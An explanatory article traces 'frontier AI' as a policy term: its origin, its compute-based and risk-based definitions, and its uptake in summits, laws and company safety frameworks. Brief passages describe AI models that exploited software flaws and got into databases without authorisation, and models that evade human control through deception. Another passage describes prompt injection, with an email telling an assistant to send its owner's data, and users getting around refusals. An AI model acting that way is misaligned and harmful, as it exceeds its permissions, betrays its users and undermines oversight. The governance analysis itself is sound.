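# "Frontier AI" as a policy term: its origin, its definitions and its critics

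## What "frontier AI" refers to and why the term is disputed

"Frontier AI" is a policy term for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, which can draft text, write software and answer questions on almost any subject instead of doing one job. People use the term either for whatever general-purpose AI is most advanced at a given time or for general-purpose AI that could be severely dangerous. Governments and AI companies took up the term in 2023, and by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank.

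SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" by the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of its abilities. The threshold is 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the Act's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial archive copy. Grok 3, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, appears to exceed it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that Grok 3's training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The figure doesn't come from xAI, so calling Grok 3 a frontier model under the Act is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because Epoch marks the estimate as high-precision and it would have to be more than four times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold.

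OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in the relative usage, because it was about as advanced as general-purpose AI got when OpenAI released it in March 2023. But it falls short of California's definition. Epoch estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of what that definition requires. The term may well refer to different models in a speech and in a statute.

Supporters of the term think that a small number of models need rules that would be pointless or too burdensome if applied to other developers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the usual reason, which is that the most advanced models are likely to be good at many tasks, and their developers cannot reliably predict which ones beforehand or list them all afterwards. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding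 burdening smaller companies" behind it. Supporters can also point to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a GovAI report first published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in which Scott Singer and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented. They cite models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into external databases without authorisation.

Critics reply that the term is vague, that it presupposes dangers from systems nobody has built yet, and that it draws regulators towards some harms at the expense of others. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review also from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. It is harder to establish whether a term steers policy. The review cites Krafft and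 colleagues, who found that policymakers lean towards definitions of AI based on human-like performance, while researchers more often define it by technical function, and suggested that this might prime policymakers to think about future threats. Their finding concerns the word "AI", though, and applies to "frontier AI" only by analogy.

### Foundation models and training compute

Under California's SB 53, a frontier model must be a foundation model as well as exceed the training threshold of 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set and can be used for many different tasks, and SB 53 adds that it must be designed for general output. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. Companies usually turn one foundation model into several products, such as a chat assistant and a coding tool, by training it further on narrower material, which is called fine-tuning.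 The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) count towards the threshold, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting the work into stages.

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations involved. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations performed per second.

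A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. So a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13) needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of California's threshold. Making both the model and the data set four times larger would increase compute sixteenfold, to 9.6 × 10^25, which is still just below the threshold.

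Real models fit the same arithmetic. Epoch estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and working backwards from that figure gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Two complications are common. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters go into the formula. The formula also leaves out the practice answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of compute in recent models.

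Developers can easily calculate a model's training compute because they have the numbers. Outsiders often don't, so they have to estimate it, for example from the hardware used. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's successor to Grok 3, took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, but it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. It puts the whole run at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which works out to about 560 trillion operations per chip per second. If a company publishes too little for this method, Epoch infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

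Epoch had to estimate the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from the likely size of Anthropic's earlier models. Its estimate was 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which it labelled speculative, and it thought the true figure probably lay between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. California's threshold falls within that range. *Legal Considerations* describes training compute as easy to measure, monitor and verify. That seems right for the company doing the training, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether Claude Opus 4 counts as a frontier model in California.

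### Inputs, capability and risk

Definitions of frontier AI are based on a model's inputs, its capability, its risk, or a mixture of these, and a good deal of confusion comes from switching between them. Inputs are what a developer puts into a model, such as training compute, the number of parameters and the size of the data set. Capability is what the model can do. Risk is the harm that may follow, considering both its likelihood and its severity.

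Capability and risk are the two concepts that people most often confuse. If a model can guide a novice through the early steps of making a biological weapon, that is a capability. The risk also depends on who has access to the model, whether its safeguards hold up, whether the novice could find the same guidance in a library, and whether he could do the laboratory work. Policymakers have treated such facts differently. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 (Executive Order 14110) covered models with certain dangerous capabilities even if their developers had added safeguards against misuse. Under SB 53, by contrast, information that a model gives out does not count towards "catastrophic risk" if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

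Most people who want special rules for frontier AI ultimately care about risk. *Legal Considerations* explains why lawmakers nonetheless tend to define frontier AI by inputs such as training compute. Risk is very hard to measure, and the science of safety testing is young. Capability is somewhat easier to measure, but test sets for general-purpose models are hard to build, and nobody can run them until the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, which is a large advantage for a rule meant to apply during development.

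A compute threshold measures risk only indirectly. It uses compute as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and capability as a proxy for risk. A dangerous model may fall below the threshold if engineers find ways to get the same performance from less compute, and a model far above it may pose little danger. To allow for this, the EU's AI Act defines its top category by "high impact capabilities" and treats training compute above 10^25 FLOP as grounds for presuming them.

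SB 53 uses all three ideas for different purposes. Compute, an input, determines which models the Act covers. Large developers must publish how they decide whether a covered model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they would reduce that risk. An objection to the compute threshold therefore concerns who the Act covers and leaves open whether its duties are sensible.

### The legal force of the documents

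How much a loose definition matters depends heavily on what sort of document it is in.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* names "frontier AI models" as the anchoring term of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. A summit declaration records a shared view but creates no duty that a court could enforce, so a vague term does little direct harm there. Vagueness may even be useful, since governments with different models in mind can sign the same sentence. It becomes a problem if someone later copies the term into a document with more legal force.

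Voluntary commitments are promises by companies, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made around the Seoul summit of 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026. Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) places the accord among the US administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. A loose term lets each company decide which of its models a promise covers, and outsiders will struggle to show that a company broke it. However, wording that a company chose for itself can acquire legal consequences. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

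An executive order directs US government agencies, and it can reach companies where existing statutes give the president that power. Biden's order imposed reporting duties on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It described these models broadly, required the Department of Commerce to write precise technical conditions, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. An agency with such instructions can fix a poor definition fairly quickly, but a new president can revoke the order, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

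A statute stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down, so mistakes in it can do lasting harm. *Legal Considerations* says that if a statute regulates "frontier models" without clearly defining them, some companies will spend money complying with rules that do not apply to them, others will be punished for breaking rules they thought did not apply, and the public will pay for the litigation. The definition is especially important in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another US think tank, notes that both put obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have bound auditors and companies that supply computing power. When only developers have duties, the law does not cover a model that falls outside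 the definition.

"Frontier" seems at least as open to argument as "small", a word that has already led to litigation over electric motors. A federal energy statute covers "small electric motors", but its definition is not precise enough to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that set the range at 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower is not small. The department won in 2011 because federal courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *Legal Considerations* concludes that if Congress ever passes a law on frontier models, agencies will have a harder time defending their definitions unless Congress has explicitly told them to write some.

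The definition also matters more when the powers attached to it are greater. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so wrongly including or excluding a company mainly affects whether it has to publish documents and report incidents. In November 2026 the Governor of California's office announced recommendations that go further, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), including compulsory independent testing, authority for the state to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals are not yet binding. The announcement refers both to standards for "all AI companies" and to oversight of "powerful AI models", but a bill would have to specify which models the state could order a company to switch off.

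## How the term arose, 2018 to July 2023

People called technology "frontier" long before they applied the word to AI. Brigitte Nerlich's *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public, traces the phrase starting from the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines the adjective as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology". The dictionary's first example, from a 1955 issue of the American magazine *Ordnance*, calls research "the lifeblood of frontier technology" and refers to guided missiles. The other is a 2018 tweet that lists AI among several frontier technologies that might help with health and development. The word itself did not imply danger, even when it was applied to missiles.

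The phrase "frontier AI" seems to have appeared around 2018. Nerlich searched Nexis, a news database, and found several early uses in Chinese sources. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported a promise by Wan Gang, China's science minister, to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". In Scopus, a database of academic papers, Nerlich found nine results for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest result for each phrase was a 2019 paper by Chinese researchers, one on medicine and one on finance. The finance paper counted expert systems, a decades-old technique, among its frontier technologies, so "frontier" there can't have meant only the most capable systems of the day.

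Nerlich may well have missed earlier uses, because she skimmed the hundreds of irrelevant results that Nexis also returned about next, last and final frontiers. Some of her examples are also ambiguous, since "frontier AI research" may just mean AI research at the frontier. Either way, these writers had no need to say which systems counted as frontier AI.

### Researchers' use of the word in early 2023

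By May 2023 researchers at AI companies were using "frontier" for a particular group of models and for the companies that built them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for any tendency to use them harmfully. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others worked at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper mentions "frontier AI developers" before defining any terms, which suggests that the authors expected readers to know the phrase. Google DeepMind's blog post on the paper, quoted in The Decoder, referred to a responsible developer "operating at the frontier of AI capabilities".

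The definition Shevlane and colleagues eventually gave was explicitly loose. They placed a model at the frontier if its abilities were close to or above the average of the most capable existing models and it also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They included the first condition because more capable models can do more things, including harmful ones, and the second because researchers understand new kinds of model less well. In a footnote, they acknowledged that working out "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls.

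This definition does not require a model to be dangerous. It is a version of the relative usage, with novelty added. But the paper already suggested possible regulations for frontier models, such as a minimum period of testing before release.

### The definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*

The usage that makes danger part of the meaning comes from a white paper published on 6 July 2023. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had 24 authors, eight of whom listed an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The other fifteen came from:

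- policy and research organisations (GovAI, the Brookings Institution, the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Convergence Analysis, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation);
- universities (Cambridge, Harvard, Toronto, Virginia, Washington and the University of California, Los Angeles);
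- the law firm Akin Gump.

Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, did most to write the paper and set its direction. The paper has many other authors, and it carries a disclaimer that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by anyone's employer, so readers cannot take it as OpenAI's official position.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks ...".

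The definition gives no measure of "highly capable". Its limit to "foundation models" leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. The paper's example is a drug-discovery system that researchers used to generate toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted law would suit such tools better, because their makers usually intend or can foresee the harm. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune into such a tool would still fall under the definition.

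The definition uses "could", a word to which critics later objected, because many of the proposed duties apply before anyone knows what a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that regulators should assume the next generation of models might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though it did not take the models already on the market to have them. This implies that GPT-4 was not yet frontier AI in the paper's sense, though it was in the relative sense.

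"Frontier AI Regulation" gives four examples of "dangerous capabilities": helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with not having access. "Severe risks" means significant physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or by accident. The paper does not claim to know where the line falls. "Public safety" is sometimes expanded to "public safety and global security". A GovAI blog post used the longer phrase four days after the paper, and the UK government reused the post's wording that September for its renamed Frontier AI Taskforce.

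The paper describes this definition as "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes". It makes proposals intended to apply to at least some AI development and leaves the exact boundary to others.

### Why the authors wanted special rules

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI by its potential dangers and gave three reasons why it needs its own rules: the "unexpected capabilities problem", the "deployment safety problem" and the "proliferation problem".

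A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data, but particular skills can improve abruptly, which makes some capabilities unexpected. The paper cites examples such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Users may also improve a model's performance after release by telling it to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine. A developer might therefore release a model with a dangerous capability without knowing it.

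The claim about abrupt jumps was already in dispute. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors had argued that such jumps are mostly a product of how researchers score the tests. A test that rewards only exactly right answers may show a leap where partial credit would show steady progress. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which partial-credit measure would predict them. This reply seems reasonable, because a regulator needs a forecast and a smooth curve found afterwards doesn't provide one.

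The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control how a released model behaves. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in text the model will read, such as an email telling an AI assistant to send them its owner's data. And the same ability may be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. For example, companies and propagandists both have a use for copywriting.

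Proliferation is a problem because using a model is far cheaper than building it. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to train one. A model may spread because its developer publishes it, a thief takes it or a rival reproduces it. Rivals tended to reproduce a model within a year or two. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the parameters on public websites within a week. The paper warns that its examples of proliferation may not be typical.

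"Frontier AI Regulation" concluded from these problems that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would leave gaps. Regulators can supervise a power company, but they can't easily supervise an unknown criminal who has obtained a general-purpose model. That is a good argument for putting some duties on developers. It doesn't by itself show why only frontier developers should have them, because ordinary foundation models also show unexpected capabilities, behave in unintended ways and leak. The case for treating frontier developers separately depends on how severe the harm could be, which in July 2023 was still largely a forecast.

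### The proposed measures

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a regime with three parts. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards. Regulators would get more information about frontier development through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Finally, some mechanism would make companies comply. The options ranged from voluntary certification, through fines by a supervisory authority, to requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model.

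Licensing development is the most intrusive of these options. The authors argued it may be necessary because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use models internally first. They compared it with US rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens, which also apply at the research stage. But they wanted licences only for the riskiest activities, and thought requiring them for the AI systems of 2023 could be excessive.

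The standards were more modest. Developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and controllability, let outside experts examine it, decide how to release it based on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring it afterwards, perhaps with a light reassessment every three months. If a model could design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. The authors thought versions of these standards would also suit existing models.

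"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges dangers in its own scheme. Licensing might concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, governments might abuse their new authority, and rules that draw on industry expertise might favour industry. The executive summary says that "risks posed by current AI systems should be urgently addressed" and calls frontier regulation one part of a broader set of policies.

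### Appendix A and the search for a legal definition

In Appendix A, Anderljung and colleagues discuss how to define frontier AI in law. They say a legal definition should cover all the models that need regulation and no others. It should also be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply and flexible enough to cope with technical progress. For frontier AI, they want the definition to cover only models that there is good reason to think could be sufficiently dangerous, and to let developers know before training whether a planned model falls under it. These two aims are hard to combine, since the best evidence of danger usually comes from testing a finished model.

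A legislature could let an expert regulator keep and revise a list of which capabilities count as dangerous enough. The regulator might extend the list until it burdened harmless development, which the paper calls "regulatory creep". The legislature could limit this by specifying what the regulator must consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm, although these would be difficult and contentious to estimate. "Foundation model" is also vague, because training data can fall between the clearly broad, such as a huge collection of web text, and the clearly narrow, such as weather records. A regulator might do better to list particular model designs or behaviours.

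The hardest task is to identify which planned models could turn out to be dangerous. One option is a compute threshold. The paper suggests 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order and California's SB 53. Such a threshold is easy to check in advance and would tend to exempt small developers, since that much compute would have cost around $100 million or more.

A fixed compute threshold has two weaknesses, and the authors tentatively suggest a remedy for each. First, models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous as algorithms improve, so a formula could lower the threshold whenever newer models do better on standard tests. Second, if a developer openly releases a model just below the threshold, someone else can train it further and push it above the threshold. Minimal duties on the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of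 the threshold compute might help with that.

The other main option is to regulate only models expected to be more capable than any already shown to be safe. The advantage is that the regulated group shrinks as testing clears more models. But models can be hard to compare. A new model may use less compute and data than a known safe one but have a more efficient algorithm, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether that makes it riskier. A regulator would need detailed and commercially sensitive information to decide.

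The paper made no definite recommendation and found none of the approaches fully satisfying. But it said any law should have clear exemptions, perhaps for every model below 10^26 FLOP, so that small and academic developers would know they were exempt.

They also disagreed about the basic concept. Some preferred to define frontier development by its novelty, as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for instance by using more training compute than any model already in use. This definition would avoid having to judge a model's danger before deciding whether the law applies. It is also much closer to what Shevlane and colleagues had meant in May. So the ambiguity between the most advanced models and the severely dangerous ones was already there when the founding paper was written, and didn't come from careless readers.

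### Did OpenAI coin the term?

In October 2023, about two weeks before the UK's AI Safety Summit, the responsible-AI advocate Jack Stilgoe complained that the government had let the AI industry set the summit's agenda, and wrote that OpenAI had coined "Frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. He said that the first proper definition he could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which was written mostly by people outside OpenAI, and that he understood the phrase to be older. The exchange, recorded on Making Science Public, prompted Nerlich's search.

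Stilgoe was wrong if "coined" means "used first". The phrase had been in print since at least 2018, and none of the early examples Nerlich found came from OpenAI.

Stilgoe's claim is easier to defend if he meant that OpenAI helped to turn a loose description into a category for regulation. Two of the three main contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, and the paper appeared on an OpenAI website at the same time as the preprint. But OpenAI did not do this alone. Nearly half of the May paper's authors came from Google DeepMind, and that paper had already defined the frontier and suggested rules for models on it. Seven people, from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, signed both papers. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* added a whole regulatory scheme with frontier AI as its subject, the earliest that Nerlich or Ó hÉigeartaigh identified. Its authors had already held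 a workshop on a draft, so some people knew the category before it was public. A fairer version of Stilgoe's claim would credit a relatively small network of company staff and policy researchers.

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

About two weeks after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, a White House document used the word "frontier" to define its scope. The document set out voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) counts eight commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists several, including security testing, protection of model parameters, watermarks for AI-generated audio and images,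 and public reports on what systems can and cannot do.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) restricts it to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The full scope sentence, which Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* reproduces, gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of the models that a new one would have to surpass. "Frontier" here means the existing state of the art, so those commitments did not cover the best models the companies were already selling. *Frontier AI Regulation* was also aimed at the next generation, but the White House text required only that a model be more powerful, not that it pose any particular danger. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) for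 a second round of companies replaced the industry frontier with each company's own most advanced model, so the commitments could still apply to the next release from a company some way behind the leaders.

The companies intended the July commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Until then, little would compel them to keep the commitments. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Ee and O’Brien's GovAI blog post, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the text also did not explain how companies should decide whether to release a model openly, or whether worrying test results would stop a release. Microsoft's president,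 Brad Smith, went further than the joint pledge and backed licences for "highly capable models". Claims Journal (2023) reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared the cost of such rules would entrench the largest firms.

On 26 July, five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices and enabling independent, standardised evaluations. The Forum defined frontier models relative to the most advanced existing ones, without requiring them to be dangerous. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the commitments but were not members of the Forum. All four founders had links to the two earlier papers. Staff from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Anthropic's Jack Clark had co-written the May paper.

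## How governments and companies took up the term

Within about three months of the Frontier Model Forum's launch, the UK government had carried "frontier AI" from company pledges into international diplomacy.

### The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce

The UK first used the term officially for a team it had originally called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Rishi Sunak's government gave the team £100 million in spring 2023. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman published by GovAI, its purpose was at first largely economic, with the aim that the UK should have its own foundation models and use reliable ones widely. In June Sunak changed its focus to safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against racing to build artificial general intelligence, to lead it.

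The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In the team's first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth explained that a model that gets better at writing software could add to cybersecurity threats, and one that gets better at modelling biology could add to biological threats. The definition that came with the new name, quoted in UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), followed GovAI's in defining frontier AI by its potential danger.

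Sunak had changed the team's purpose three months before it was renamed, so the word "frontier" can't have caused the change. The team also kept its economic aims. In a statement recorded in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating risk, but they still expected it to find public-sector uses for frontier models.

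Hogarth also used "frontier AI" to describe a field of expertise. When he arrived in June, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years' experience between them. He wanted the government to test models itself because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised his team deep access to their models.

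### The Bletchley Park summit

By the end of October the government had switched to the relative usage. Its guide to the international summit at Bletchley Park, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model no longer had to be dangerous to qualify. The wording resembles the Frontier Model Forum's definition, quoted by Making Science Public, which covers models that "exceed" the most advanced existing ones. By adding "match", the UK included the best models already on sale. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) accordingly gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. It left out powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

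According to the guide, the organisers had still chosen these systems for the risks they might pose, and the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of human control. The organisers left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums, a choice that drew protests.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the resulting text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration puts 'frontier' in quotation marks at first mention, as a word that needs explaining, and drops them afterwards. Its definition repeats the phrase about matching or exceeding today's most advanced models but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A general-purpose model therefore qualifies if it is advanced enough, while a narrow system must also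 be potentially harmful. The definition doesn't make clear what a narrow system would have to match, since a program that designs proteins can't sensibly be compared with a chatbot on general ability.

The signatories gave the developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, especially where systems are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". This wording treats dangerous systems as a subset of frontier AI, which is defined by comparison with the most advanced models. The signatories also accepted that the most significant capabilities of these models might cause catastrophic harm, but each country could still classify risks in its own way. In its chair's summary, published after the meeting, the UK government claimed only "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI".

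China's signature was the most contested. Some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean far less. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations. Around the same time, the UK turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Taskforce, the first official British body with "frontier AI" in its name, had used that name for only about two months.

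### The Seoul commitments

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK had also asked "frontier AI organisations" to publish their safety policies, as the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records. At the next summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024, companies jointly promised to do so.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) appeared on 21 May. The full text, in AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen organisations:

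- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- from elsewhere, Cohere (Canada), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea) and Zhipu AI (China).

Four more joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax, both Chinese, and the US companies Magic and Nvidia.

The companies mainly promised to publish, before the next summit, in France, safety frameworks focused on severe risks. Each company would assess its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", a company that could not bring the risk back below a threshold would not develop or deploy the model. The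 companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for meeting these commitments, and to be open about them except where openness would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

The commitments define frontier AI almost exactly as the UK's summit guide had, without Bletchley's addition of narrow AI. They also drop "today's" and compare only with "the most advanced models", so the category presumably moves as those models improve. The definition requires no judgement about danger, an advantage it shares with the novelty-based definition that some of the July white paper's authors preferred. The commitments address danger only through the thresholds, which each company sets for itself.

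The commitments apply only to frontier models, which must at least match the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a signatory whose best model trails the leaders has promised very little. The commitments also don't name anyone to decide whether a model is close enough.

Governments also used the term in a ministerial statement at Seoul, in which 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would define when a model's capabilities, such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to build, would pose severe risks if not mitigated. China did not join the Seoul Declaration, the governments' main text, although the Chinese company Zhipu had signed the companies' text.

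### The company policies that followed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The companies had accepted the Paris summit in February as their deadline, so the commitments made in Seoul probably contributed to the increase.

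METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps track of these policies. Of the twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), seven have "frontier" in the title. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework do not. The seven cover quite different risks:

| Company | Title | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) |
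| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; cyberattacks |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malware; child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
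| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination |

Most of these policies deal with weapons and cyberattacks, as one would expect from the July white paper. The exception is Cohere's, which deals with discrimination and insecure code, both problems of ordinary commercial AI. A company could evidently put "frontier" in the title without concentrating on catastrophe, although Cohere had promised at Seoul to publish a framework focused on severe risks.

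According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty signatories had not published such a framework by the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. Models small enough for a phone are unlikely to match the most advanced ones, so Samsung's framework may not concern frontier AI as the commitments define it.

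*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every good practice its peers already followed would have scored 54%, three times the median. By July 2026 several large developers had published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

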